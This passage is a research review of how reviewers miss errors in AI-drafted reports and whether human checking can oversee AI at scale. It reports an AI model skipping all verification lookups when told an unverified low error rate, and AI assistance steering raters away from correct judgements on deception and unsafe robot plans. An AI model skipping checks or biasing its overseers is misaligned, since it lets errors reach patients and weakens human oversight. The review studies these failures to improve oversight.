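Lijo tested some of these predictions on an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5. It reviewed short briefs with nine figures about three companies, and each brief had either one wrong figure or none. The model could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, so checking a whole brief took nine lookups. In its instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes and each missed error as 600. A full check therefore took 27 minutes and was worthwhile when more than 4.5% of drafts were wrong (27 ÷ 600).

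When the instructions gave the true error rate, the model checked nothing in about three-quarters of reviews when the rate was 2% and checked everything when it was 10% or more. In 96% of these reviews it made either no lookups or all nine, whereas under the formula checking should increase gradually with the error rate.

In another part of the test, 30% of the drafts were wrong. When the instructions falsely gave the error rate as 3%, the model made 7.2 fewer lookups on average than when they gave the true rate, and 22.5% of the final briefs contained a wrong figure, compared with none. Every error in the final briefs came from a review in which the model had not looked up a line that would have exposed it. Adding an instruction to treat the stated rate as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model described the rate as unverified and then checked nothing.

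As Lijo points out, this is not direct evidence about people. The instructions stated the costs, so the model was partly doing the arithmetic it had been given. A doctor has to judge the costs without that help and may also be tired, bored or overconfident.

### Do people check more when more is at stake?

People seem to weigh effort against reward. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) ran five studies in which 731 online workers had to find the right exit from a maze. A simulated AI suggested one of four exits and was right about 80% of the time.

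In the study of rewards, 114 people solved large mazes for a bonus of either 1 cent or 50 cents per correct answer. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was 50 cents. If the reported estimates are log-odds, as they appear to be, the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion were about 2.5 times as high with the 1-cent bonus.

When the AI's suggestions were wrong a fifth of the time, checking one was worth about 10 cents with the larger bonus and 0.2 cents with the smaller bonus of one cent. At the study's base pay of $4 for 20 minutes, people earned 10 cents in about half a minute and 0.2 cents in less than a second. Accepting the AI's answer unchecked was therefore sensible when only a cent was at stake.

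Vasconcelos and colleagues also varied how hard the answers were to check. In the largest mazes, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the AI's proposed route was highlighted on the maze, because they could see where it went through a wall. Written directions such as "left, up, right" did not help. In the easiest mazes, highlighting made no difference, presumably because people could solve them quickly anyway.

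The studies support Lijo's assumption that people respond to the effort and benefits of checking, but they do not show that people check the right amount. The maze tasks carried no risk of harm, and Vasconcelos and colleagues warn that the results may not extend to high-stakes work. The results do suggest that simulations could underestimate how carefully doctors check drafts for real patients.

Rewards also matter in searches for rare targets. Koch and Perona (2009), in *Homo economicus in visual search*, report that higher rewards for detection made up for rarity, and that a model in which people maximise their expected reward accurately predicted detection. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that paying more for rare targets helped people find them, but that rarity still influenced the search more than reward did. In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs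 and Breast Cancers*, researchers who study the tendency to miss rare targets say that people have little voluntary control over it. These views are compatible if people adapt to rewards through practice without deciding to.

### Misses that saving effort does not explain

Some people miss rare targets because their minds wander. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people look for a T among Ls, with a T in either 10% or 50% of the displays. After a quarter of the searches, they asked participants whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses when targets were rare.

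People whose minds had wandered also took longer to decide that no target was present. Someone rationally saving effort would accept missing some targets to save time, but these people missed targets and took longer. The evidence is not conclusive, because participants reported their own mind wandering and the researchers could not assign it at random. People may also let their minds wander because they think little is at stake.

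Other misses come from answering too quickly. Fleck and Mitroff let ten more participants press a key to reverse their previous answer. When 2% of images contained a tool, this option cut their misses from 27% to 10%. The participants had apparently noticed many of the tools just after answering that there were none. Fleck and Mitroff doubt that this happens much in radiology, where a reading usually takes 30 to 90 seconds. It might be more common when a radiologist signs an all-clear draft after 12 seconds.

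*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier series of experiments in which making people respond more slowly did not improve their detection of rare targets. This suggests that haste did not cause most of the misses.

Lijo's model also cannot explain why radiologists failed to report a lesion after looking at the area around it for more than nine seconds, since they had already spent the time. A stricter criterion could account for some of these cases, but in the study where radiologists spoke aloud, most misses were failures to recognise the lesion.

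Saving effort also doesn't explain the confidence of the programmers who missed silent defects. If they knew they had skipped useful checks, they should have been less sure of their work. The wheel of fortune experiment is a clearer case of bias, because rewards for accuracy did not reduce the influence of a meaningless number.

### Separating thrift from bias

Existing studies of drafts rarely distinguish misplaced trust from a reasonable decision to check less. In an experiment that Lijo discusses, Dell'Acqua and colleagues deliberately chose a task that GPT-4 handled badly and gave it to consultants. Consultants working alone were right 84.5% of the time and took 37.7 minutes on average. Those who had GPT-4 and some guidance on using it were right 60.0% of the time and took 26.2 minutes. The AI saved 11.5 minutes per task and added 24.5 wrong answers per 100 tasks, so it was worth using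 only if avoiding a wrong answer was worth less than about 47 minutes of work. The consultants may have trusted GPT-4 too much, or they may have decided that a wrong answer in an experiment would matter very little to them.

The same problem affects the study in which physicians missed two-thirds of the errors in drafted replies to patients. If the physicians knew that 22% of the drafts were wrong and took a minute on average to find an error, then under Lijo's model they checked the right amount only if missing an error was worse than repairing it by the equivalent of about seven minutes of their time. That figure is absurdly low for a real child with ketoacidosis, but perhaps not for a simulated patient. Physicians who thought that far fewer than 22% of the drafts were wrong would also have checked too little, even if they took the stakes seriously.

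Researchers could test whether radiologists miss lesions omitted from drafts because checking is not worth the effort. They would tell radiologists the drafts' true error rate, vary the bonus for a correct final report, and offer the same bonuses to a comparison group working without drafts. If effort is the explanation, a large bonus should make radiologists with drafts check for longer and detect close to as many lesions as the comparison group.

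A remaining gap would not prove bias, because when a good draft mentions no lesion, that is real evidence that there is none. To remove that evidence, the researchers could take scans with one doubtful spot each and toss a coin to decide whether the draft mentions it. The radiologists would know about the coin toss, so a rational one would ignore whether the draft mentioned the spot. They would also spend a fixed time on every scan, so that nobody could finish early by checking less. If they still reported the spot more often when the draft mentioned it, the difference would be bias, as in the wheel-of-fortune experiment.

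Testing whether checking less is a reasonable response would require many drafts at realistic error rates. Detecting a drop from 60% to 45% in the share of errors caught takes about 170 errors in each group, even if every reading is independent. If 2% of drafts are wrong, each group would have to review 8,500 drafts. If 20% are wrong, 850 would be enough, but the radiologists would then have much more reason to check than they do in ordinary work.

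## What helps reviewers catch more errors?

A remedy can help reviewers catch more errors by making them better at telling wrong lines from right ones, or by making them more willing to change any line, which also leads them to change more correct ones. Most remedies also take time, and saving time is the main reason for using drafts. In the hospitals Huang and colleagues studied, drafts saved about 29 seconds per X-ray, so a safeguard that took longer than that would make radiologists slower than working without drafts.

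### Judging before seeing the draft

A draft cannot influence the opinion a reviewer forms before reading it. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) describes a test of this idea and two related ones with 199 online workers. Participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace in order to cut the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested a replacement. In a quarter of the questions, its list left out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, so it suggested replacing the wrong one. This resembles an omission in a draft, although participants could find the missing ingredient in the photograph.

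Some participants saw the suggestion immediately. Others had to answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing it. The researchers call these three designs cognitive forcing because they push people to think before accepting an answer.

| Participants who chose the right ingredient to replace | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
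| Questions where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing recovered 19 of the 41 percentage points that people lost by seeing its suggestion. But forcing hardly changed overall accuracy, which implies that people did slightly worse with it when the AI was right (about 67%, compared with 72% without it). The two effects roughly cancelled out because the AI was wrong so often. If only 2% of its suggestions had been wrong, the same changes would have lowered overall accuracy by four to five points.

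The three forcing designs produced similar results, so the experiment does not show that answering first works better than waiting. A 30-second wait is also long for this task, since participants averaged about 35 seconds per question. People who trusted the AI more did worse on the questions it got wrong, so a hospital that chose the design its staff said they trusted most could pick a less safe one.

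*Who Goes First?* (2022) describes a similar experiment with 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked each of 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's assessment alongside the X-ray. The other eight gave provisional answers first, then saw the assessment and could change their answers. The AI put a red triangle next to every finding it rated at least 60% likely.

Radiologists who saw the triangles from the start reported 71% of the marked findings, compared with 65% for those who answered before seeing them. The triangle itself seems to have influenced them. Radiologists who saw the triangles from the start reported 48% of findings that the AI rated just above the threshold and 20% of those just below it, although the AI was almost equally sure of both. Among radiologists who answered first, the figures were 40% and 25%.

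For findings on which radiologists usually agree, those who answered first were right more often when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) and less often when it was right (94% against 96%). Overall accuracy was about the same, at 90% and 91%, but comparing overall accuracy is not very informative because only 7% of the possible findings were present, so reporting nothing would have scored 93%.

The radiologists who answered first revised only 70 of their 10,560 answers, including about 5% of those that disagreed with the AI. Answering first therefore protected them from bad advice partly by making them ignore advice, including good advice. Reviewers who answer first don't always keep their answers, though. In the earlier mammography experiment, the six breast radiologists changed a correct answer to match a wrong AI rating in about a third of cases.

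The veterinary radiologists who answered first were not measurably slower. Their median time per image was 139 seconds, compared with 152 for the others, though individual speeds varied so much that the study could have missed a large difference. But they thought the AI helped their speed less, rating that benefit 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.2 for the others.

Both groups had to fill in the same form, whereas a radiologist with a draft report hopes to avoid most of the work. If radiologists read the whole scan before opening the draft, it would save them only writing time. Some English breast screening centres hide the first reader's decision from the second, and they can keep the readings independent because the programme already pays for two full readings. Radiologists could instead note only their main findings before opening the draft, which would take less time but give less protection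 against errors elsewhere in the report.

### Showing evidence without a verdict

An AI can also help reviewers by finding evidence about a claim without saying whether the claim is true. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this with online workers who judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. An AI assistant had searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and reached a verdict. Different groups of workers saw different parts of its output.

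The main results come from the 280 sentences on which the assistant was least confident. Workers who saw only the assistant's search results and quotations, not its verdict, were right 79.3% of the time when the verdict was correct, compared with 71.3% for unaided workers. When the verdict was wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5% for unaided workers, but this difference was not statistically significant.

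Workers who also saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict were even more accurate when the verdict was right, at 86%, but significantly less accurate than unaided workers when it was wrong. Evidence without a verdict was the only form of help that significantly improved overall accuracy. In another version, seeing two opposing arguments about each sentence neither helped nor harmed workers, possibly because they ignored both.

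Quotations may help because workers can compare them with the claim and reach their own conclusion. A quotation can be accurate and relevant even if the assistant drew the wrong conclusion from it.

Checking the evidence was still slow. In a follow-up with search results and quotations, workers judged 14.8 sentences an hour. At that pace, a document with 100 factual sentences would take almost seven hours to check.

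The benefit also disappeared as workers became more practised. In a later round with the same pool of workers, unaided accuracy on all 1,918 sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Evidence no longer made a significant difference on the difficult sentences, and workers who saw the assistant's full output did worse than those without help. An experienced lawyer or radiologist might therefore gain less from this remedy than a novice.

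AI help can still bias reviewers when it doesn't include a verdict. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes a study in which 450 nursing students and a dozen nurses rated how worried they were about patients in ten past intensive care cases. They had either no AI help, an AI prediction of how likely the patient was to need emergency attention, AI annotations highlighting relevant data, or both the prediction and the annotations.

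Participants distinguished emergencies from other cases 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. A drop of 100% presumably means that they were no more worried about emergencies than about other patients, and a larger drop that they were more worried about the other patients.

Adding annotations to the predictions made no significant difference, so the annotations did not help people notice a bad prediction. Annotations alone had an effect similar to that of the predictions, but weaker. An AI that makes a wrong prediction about a patient may also highlight the wrong data, and someone who looks mainly at that data could reach the same wrong conclusion.

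Whether highlights help may depend on what they draw attention to. In *HoT* (2025), highlights linked an AI's reasoning to the supporting facts in the question. People checked answers faster with these highlights but were worse at spotting wrong ones. In *Explaining with Contrastive Phrasal Highlighting* (2023), highlights showed bilingual reviewers where a translation seemed to differ in meaning from the original. With these highlights, the reviewers caught more critical errors, and the improvement was significant for negation errors, such as a missing "not", which reviewers often overlook.

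This fits anchoring research, which found that thinking about how something differs from the anchor weakens the anchor's influence, while thinking about similarities does not. The two experiments used different tasks and people, so they are only weak evidence for that finding. But a drafting tool that highlights possible conflicts between the report and the scan seems more promising than one that highlights support for its draft.

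### Flagging the uncertain parts

A drafting system could mark the lines where its confidence is lowest, so that reviewers can spend most of their time on those. At the Radiological Society of North America's 2026 annual conference, researchers presented a similar system for mammograms. It labels the AI's result as a reliable positive, a reliable negative or too uncertain to rely on.

Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, reports a mean sensitivity of 95% with this guidance (93% in the article's summary), 73.3% with standard AI and 61.7% without AI. The share of mammograms judged normal that really were normal (the negative predictive value) was 94.6% with the guidance and 66.4% without AI.

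The gain in sensitivity is large, but specificity and the area under the ROC curve did not differ significantly. Radiologists may have become more willing to report cancer without getting better at recognising it, or the study may have been too small to show an improvement. About a third of the mammograms that radiologists judged normal without AI showed cancer, so the test must have included far more cancers than ordinary screening. Manisha Bahl, one of the researchers, said larger studies with radiologists are needed.

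Flags can also mislead reviewers about the lines left unflagged. *SpanUQ* (2026) warns that people who see a partly highlighted response may assume that someone has checked the rest. Its method is related to a common way of estimating uncertainty, in which a model answers several times and the answers are checked for agreement. If the model confidently repeats the same false claim every time, the claim gets no flag.

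The overall detection rate depends on how many errors the flags cover:

detection rate = f × d₁ + (1 − f) × d₀

Here f is the share of errors in flagged lines, d₁ is the detection rate for those errors, and d₀ is the rate for all other errors. Suppose a reviewer catches 50% of errors without flags, but with flags catches 80% of errors in flagged lines and 27% of the rest. The drop from 50% to 27% is about the same relative drop as Taib and colleagues found for cancers that AI had failed to mark. If the flags cover 60% of errors, overall detection rises to 59%. If they cover 40%, it falls to 48%, and if they cover 20%, it falls to 38%.

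Flags are especially unhelpful for catching omissions. A system can flag an uncertain line about a lung nodule, but if the draft never mentions the nodule, there may be no line to flag. It could flag a stock phrase such as "the lungs are clear", but only if it registers some uncertainty about the lungs. A hospital that adopts flags should therefore measure detection separately for flagged and unflagged errors, because a combined average could hide a large drop in detection of unflagged errors.

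### Seeding known errors

Airport security software sometimes adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and then tells screeners whether they spotted the weapons. This practice, called threat image projection, keeps screeners alert and measures how much they miss. A hospital could similarly add errors to some of its AI-drafted reports and, before sending the reports out, remove any errors that reviewers missed.

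Experiments by Acosta, Biro and Dissanayake and their colleagues planted errors in AI drafts to measure how often reviewers caught them, but did not test whether planting errors makes reviewers more careful. Visual search studies suggest it might, since people miss fewer targets when targets are common. But they also raise more false alarms, and their ability to tell targets from non-targets hardly changes. Planting errors would therefore probably make reviewers more willing to call something an error without making them better at recognising errors.

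Telling reviewers how they did may also help. In Dissanayake's study, programmers fixed nearly twice as many silent defects after seeing their first-round results, although the tasks differed between rounds and the programmers had also had more practice.

Lijo's model of checking time gives a rough estimate of how much longer reviewers would spend checking if errors were seeded. In the earlier example, where 2% of drafts were wrong, the best checking time was 4.3 minutes and the reviewer caught 58% of errors. Suppose the hospital seeded errors in another 8% of drafts, and the reviewer treated a missed seeded error as seriously as a missed real one. The reviewer would then check for 12.3 minutes and catch 92% of errors, and the share of final reports with a real error would fall from 0.85% to 0.17%.

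But the reviewer would spend eight more minutes on each draft, while avoiding the errors would save an average of only four. In this model, the seeding does more harm than good because the reviewer was already checking the right amount. It would make more sense for reviewers who check too little because they overestimate the drafts or because other people suffer the consequences of their mistakes.

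A much lower seeding rate can be enough to measure detection, but a useful estimate takes a while. If a radiologist catches about 60% of errors, a hospital would need about 92 seeded errors to estimate that detection rate to within ten percentage points. A radiologist who signs 50 drafts a day, with one in 100 seeded, would take about 184 working days to see that many.

The estimate also applies only to errors like the ones the hospital seeds. If a hospital seeded its discharge summaries only with unsupported statements, which doctors usually caught, it would greatly overestimate how well they caught wrongly expanded abbreviations. Hospitals should also seed omissions, for instance by deleting a correct finding from a draft.

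### Letting AI settle the confident cases

An organisation can let AI decide the cases it is confident about and send people only the rest. Agarwal and colleagues tested this in their online fact-checking experiment, in which people judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. The AI, GPT-4o, estimated the probability that each statement was true. In the version that showed people the AI's estimates, the AI decided any statement it rated below 33% or above 69%.

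| Who decided | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People who saw the AI's estimate for every statement | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| AI alone | 73.3% | None |
| AI on confident cases, people with its estimate on the rest | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| AI on confident cases, people without its estimate on the rest | 74.7% | 16 seconds |

Routing cut the average human time per statement by more than half and was more accurate than having people decide every case with the AI's help. The average includes statements that the AI decided. People did worse than the AI on statements where it was confident, but better where it was uncertain.

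Hiding the AI's estimate from people made no significant difference to accuracy. When the AI is unsure, its estimate contains little useful information, so people lose almost nothing by judging the case without it. The estimate could still bias them, which is a reason to hide it.

The gain over using AI alone was modest for the effort. For every 100 statements, having people judge the uncertain ones with the AI's estimate took about 33 minutes and produced 1.6 more correct answers, or roughly 21 minutes for each extra correct answer. That much time might be reasonable for a cancer diagnosis but not for a trivia question.

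Better AI could further reduce the benefit of routing some statements to people. Agarwal and colleagues estimated the effect with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model with internet access. The model alone was right 86.4% of the time, and sending 13.9% of the statements to people would raise accuracy to only 86.7%. This estimate uses people's responses from the original experiment, so it does not account for how they might behave differently with a better AI.

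Jain and colleagues also tested routing on their Gemini sentences, 87.7% of which the AI judged correctly on its own. When groups of workers judged the 280 least certain sentences by majority vote, overall accuracy rose to 89.3% without help and 91.3% with search results and quotations. Some of the difference between those two figures may have come from practice, because workers from earlier rounds could take part again. In the later round, routing reached 90.3% without help. Jain and colleagues chose the cut-off for sending sentences to people using the same sentences, which probably makes all of these routing results slightly too favourable.

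Errors that the AI makes confidently never reach a person. Jain's figures imply that the AI got about 236 sentences wrong. About 111 of those were among the 280 sentences that went to people, and the AI settled the other 125 or so alone. Even perfect human judges would therefore have caught less than half of its errors.

Routing is also harder to apply to a draft report than to a single true-or-false statement. One report may contain twenty findings, and the AI may be unsure about only one. A drafting system could leave that line blank, so that the radiologist would write the finding instead of checking the AI's version. But it could not do this for an abnormality it had not considered, and where the law or professional rules require a person to approve each report, the radiologist would still have to check the lines the AI had filled in.

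### Having a second AI check the draft

A second AI can check a draft without getting tired or bored. In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) planted 64 errors in 50 Chinese emergency radiology reports and mixed these with 50 correct ones. Given six example reports, the model DeepSeek-R1 found 54 of the errors (84%). Two senior radiologists found 54 and 60, two mid-level radiologists 44 and 45, and two trainees 33 and 34. The model wrongly flagged 5% of the reports, and the radiologists 2% to 5%.

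In a version of the test without the examples, DeepSeek-R1 took about 92 seconds per report, and radiologists took between 109 and 193. The model's speed matters less than the time people spend reviewing its flags. When Shen and colleagues ran the model on 800 real reports, it flagged 207. A radiologist would have had to review all 207 to find the 117 that contained a real error, and the other 90 were false alarms.

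DeepSeek-R1 found all 12 planted omissions but only 4 of 8 insertions, such as "abnormal" in place of "normal". In *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models*, the same model matched radiologists overall but found only 53% of added errors, while the best radiologist found 89%.

Fox and colleagues found the opposite pattern in August 2026. They gave AI judges the transcript of each consultation and two versions of the clinical note, one correct and one with an error, and had them score each version separately. When the error was something added or altered, eight versions of the judge gave the flawed note the lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs. They did so in only 50% to 63% of pairs when the error was an omission, and guessing would achieve 50%.

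The difference probably comes from what counts as an omission. Radiology reports usually have a findings section and a short impression, and the omissions in Shen's study included abnormalities that appeared in the findings but not in the impression. The model could find these by comparing the two sections. It never saw the scans, so it could not have noticed a nodule that was missing from both, and it could recognise an invented finding only if the report contradicted itself. Fox's judges had the source, but they had to work out which facts in a long transcript were missing from the note.

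Telling an AI judge to look harder did not make it much better at recognising errors. Fox and colleagues tried different wording, scoring systems, repeated votes and automatic prompt optimisation, and these mainly changed how readily the judges flagged a note. In a separate test on medical texts with wrong statements, adding an instruction to check completeness raised detection from 87.8% to 96.8%, but it also raised false alarms from 52.8% to 72.9%. Sensitivity (d′) rose only from about 1.1 to 1.2, while the response criterion (c) fell from about −0.6 to −1.2, meaning the judge flagged texts more readily.

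Performance improved more when Fox and colleagues had the AI list the facts in the transcript and then check whether each one appeared in the note. The AI then had to answer a specific question about each fact instead of an open question about what was missing.

| AI checking method | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Correct notes that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary judge at 10% false alarms or fewer | 8.3% | 6.5% |
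| Listing and checking facts in separate steps | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Listing and checking facts in a single prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The separate steps also identified the missing fact, so a doctor could confirm the problem quickly. But even the single prompt missed almost two-thirds of the notes with omissions. If 50 of 1,000 notes had an omission, it would flag about 18 of them, along with 59 correct notes. Both methods failed when the missing fact appeared elsewhere in the note, for example when the diagnosis mentioned an examination result that the examination section left out.

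A second check is most useful if it catches errors that the reviewer would miss. If a reviewer catches 50% of omissions and an AI independently catches 37%, together they catch about 68%. But the reviewer may check less carefully because the AI is also checking. If the reviewer's detection rate fell to about 21%, the combined rate would be back to 50%. Shen and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 with radiologists, but did not test how radiologists behave when they use it.

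### Detection, caution and time

No experiment has compared all six remedies on the same drafts. The table gives the most likely effects on reviewers, based on studies that mostly used simpler tasks.

| Remedy | Detection | Criterion | Reviewer's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging first | Rises when the AI is wrong | People also reject more correct advice | Could use up most of the saving |
| Evidence without a verdict | Rises slightly for less practised people | No clear change | High if people check every claim |
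| Uncertainty flags | Rises for flagged errors, may fall for others | Possibly looser | Low |
| Seeded errors | Would probably rise | Probably looser | Extra checking on every draft |
| Routing | Confident errors reach nobody | No clear change | Falls by more than half |
| Second AI | Rises if reviewers stay careful | Depends on how readily the AI flags errors | Reviewing false alarms |

The remedies most likely to help reviewers tell errors from correct content give them something specific to compare with the draft, such as a quotation, a possible conflict with the source or the name of a missing fact. Deliberately planting errors in drafts may help reviewers who have become too trusting, but it would not help a radiologist who looks at a faint lesion and fails to recognise it.

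To catch omissions, a radiologist can read the scan before seeing the AI's draft, but this takes time. For transcripts, software can list the facts and check whether the draft includes each one, which is faster but still misses most omissions. This works less well for scans, because the software can only list abnormalities it recognises.

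## Can human verification oversee AI systems at scale?

A radiologist who checks an AI draft could have written the report without it, but AI developers need people to check far more work, some of it too hard for the checkers. In training, people rate a model's outputs and the developer adjusts the model to earn higher ratings. Before release, people judge whether the model behaves safely in tests. Later, people approve the plans and code that AI agents produce. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code.

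### The hope that checking is easier than doing

Researchers have used "scalable oversight" for two different problems. Amodei and colleagues (2016) asked how to train an AI system well with a limited amount of human supervision. Bowman and colleagues (2022) asked how to supervise systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs. Bodkin and colleagues, who cite both definitions, expect the quantity of AI output to overwhelm reviewers long before experts become unable to understand it.

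In 2018, researchers proposed several methods that rely on work being easier to check than to do. Christiano and colleagues suggested splitting a hard task into parts that a person could handle with help from AI assistants. Leike and colleagues suggested using AI systems trained on human feedback to help people evaluate more capable ones. Irving and colleagues suggested debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a judge decides between them.

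Some AI outputs take less work to check than to produce, such as a highlighted route through a maze, but finding an omission can take as much work as starting from scratch.

### Deferring to the model

Bowman and colleagues found in 2022 that people who could talk to an unreliable language model answered more questions correctly than people alone or the model alone. Participants said they had cross-examined the model and asked it for specific information, and Bowman and colleagues thought this had helped.

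In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the conversations and suggested a simpler explanation: participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. On a test of factual knowledge, participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly, and they did best when they sent none. This pattern does not prove the explanation, because hard questions could also have led to longer conversations. On a second test, about long stories that participants had no time to read in full, the number of messages made no difference. That fits the explanation, because participants would rarely have known the answers already.

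A short calculation shows how this strategy can beat both the person and the model. Suppose a person knows the answers to a share k of the questions and defers to the model on the others, and the model is right on a share a of both kinds of question:

accuracy = k + (1 − k) × a

If the person can already answer 30% of the questions (k) and the model gets 60% right (a), the pair gets 72% right. That is 12 points more than the model alone, even though the person catches errors only on questions they could already answer. If the model's accuracy rises to 95%, the gain shrinks to 1.5 points. It disappears once the model correctly answers every question the person can answer, which is the situation scalable oversight is meant for.

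Recchia and colleagues then gave people questions they were unlikely to be able to answer. In a first experiment with 192 participants, the model alone was right 75% of the time, people who talked to it were right 69% of the time, and people who also read its arguments for both possible answers were right 73% of the time. According to the extended version of *Confirmation bias* (2025), these arguments improved accuracy when the model was wrong.

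The main experiment gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they estimated how likely each answer was to be correct, read GPT-4's answer and revised their estimate. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online before giving a final estimate. Half of the freelancers also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research.

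Participants' final answers were right 73% of the time with the research questions and 74% without them, while GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. Participants spent about 16 hours each on research but would have done just as well by accepting all of GPT-4's answers.

Participants' confidence in GPT-4's answer rose when they read it, and rose again after they did their research, even when the answer was wrong. The research helped somewhat, since they moved less towards wrong answers than towards right ones. But many participants reasoned that the AI was probably right because they had found nothing to contradict it. This reasoning is sound only if the research would probably have exposed a mistake. For the items GPT-4 had got wrong, experts judged that just 39% of its suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

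Some increase in confidence would have been reasonable. If GPT-4 is right 75% of the time and research exposes a fifth of its mistakes, someone who finds nothing wrong should raise their confidence in its answer to about 79%. Both groups also saw GPT-4's answer before doing their research, so the experiment cannot show how much better they would have done without seeing it.

### Fewer corrections where they matter

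Shi and colleagues did include people who worked without AI help. Their 416 raters made 35,613 judgements on questions such as whether an AI's message was deceptive or whether a household robot should carry out a plan. The figures below use the most common answer in each group of three raters.

The study tested two kinds of help. In one, Gemini wrote subtasks and partly filled them in. In the other, Claude Sonnet supplied up to three candidate answers in random order, with short reasons.

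| Share of questions the group answered correctly | Without help | With candidate answers | With subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Questions Sonnet got wrong working alone | 36.7% | 20.6% | – |
| Questions Gemini got wrong working alone | 36.2% | – | 21.8% |

The overall figures barely changed because gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Of the roughly 1,370 questions Sonnet got wrong, unaided groups answered about 500 correctly, and groups with candidate answers about 280, or some 220 fewer. On the questions Sonnet got right, groups with candidate answers gave about 190 more correct answers than unaided groups.

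Some of the lost corrections concerned safety. Unaided groups correctly judged 89.7% of the detailed unsafe robot plans. That fell to 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with subtasks. Accuracy on safe plans rose, so the raters may have become more willing to approve any plan.

Raters seldom rejected Sonnet's top-ranked answer in favour of another on the list. On one deception test, when the top answer was wrong and another was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time. Choosing at random among the three answers would have found it a third of the time. The raters could not see Sonnet's ranking, so the reasons it gave, or the difficulty of the questions, must have misled them.

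The subtasks were meant to direct people to the parts Gemini was unsure about. But on questions about different cultures, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks, leaving people none to answer in 86.5% of sessions.

In one example, raters had to choose which of two nearly identical replies a user had preferred. One reply ended by asking about a film the user had seen. Gemini's pre-filled subtasks described the film as an irrelevant reference and answered the whole question by naming the other reply as better. All three unaided raters chose the reply with the film, which the user had preferred, while all three raters with subtasks chose the other one. Raters could not see the earlier conversation, where the film may have come up, so Gemini's objection would have seemed reasonable.

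Shi and colleagues warn that the comparisons are only observational, because they ran each condition as a separate study and have no record of assigning people at random. The questions were the same in each condition, so harder questions cannot explain the drop, but differences between the raters might. The models whose answers defined the "wrong" questions also had web search on two of the eight question sets, while the models that helped raters did not.

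A smaller study by Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, did not find this drop. They showed people the model's two most likely answers to questions where the model had low confidence, and accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. The gain was 17.4 points where the model's suggestions were right and a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where they were wrong. So AI help may not always make people worse at catching errors, but it did not make them clearly better in either study.

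In Xu's study, people who were given questions split into subtasks got none of the deception questions right. The subtasks apparently covered what a conversation was about and not whether the AI was being deceptive, so a reviewer who checked every subtask carefully would still have missed the deception.

### Would more reviewers help?

An obvious response to a low detection rate is to add reviewers. Whether this works depends on how an organisation combines their judgements.

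Suppose each reviewer catches an error with probability 0.3. If three people review a draft independently and the majority decides, they catch it only when at least two of them notice it:

3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 21.6%

Most people miss the error, and voting amplifies whatever most people do. A majority vote of three people therefore catches the error less often than one person does, and a majority vote of seven catches it even less often, 12.6% of the time.

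If one flag is enough to stop the draft, the three reviewers fail only when all of them miss the error:

1 − 0.7³ = 65.7%

Stopping a draft when any of the three reviewers flags it also produces more false alarms. If each reviewer independently flags 5% of correct drafts, about 14% of correct drafts will be flagged by at least one of them. Among 1,000 drafts of which 20 are wrong, the reviewers would flag 13 of the wrong ones and about 140 correct ones. Someone would then have to examine all the flagged drafts, and that person could make the same mistakes.

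The 65.7% figure also holds only if reviewers miss errors independently. Suppose instead that half of the errors are fairly visible and each reviewer catches 60% of them, while nobody notices the other half. Each reviewer still catches 30% overall, but three together catch only 47%, and no number of reviewers can catch more than 50%. Reviewers who read the same draft probably miss many of the same errors, because the same sentences seem plausible to all of them.

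The benefit of voting depends on how accurate individual raters are, as Shi's results for unaided raters illustrate. On the questions about different cultures, individuals were right 60.2% of the time and groups of three 71.0%. On the deception test where individuals were right 45.8% of the time, groups reached only 46.9%.

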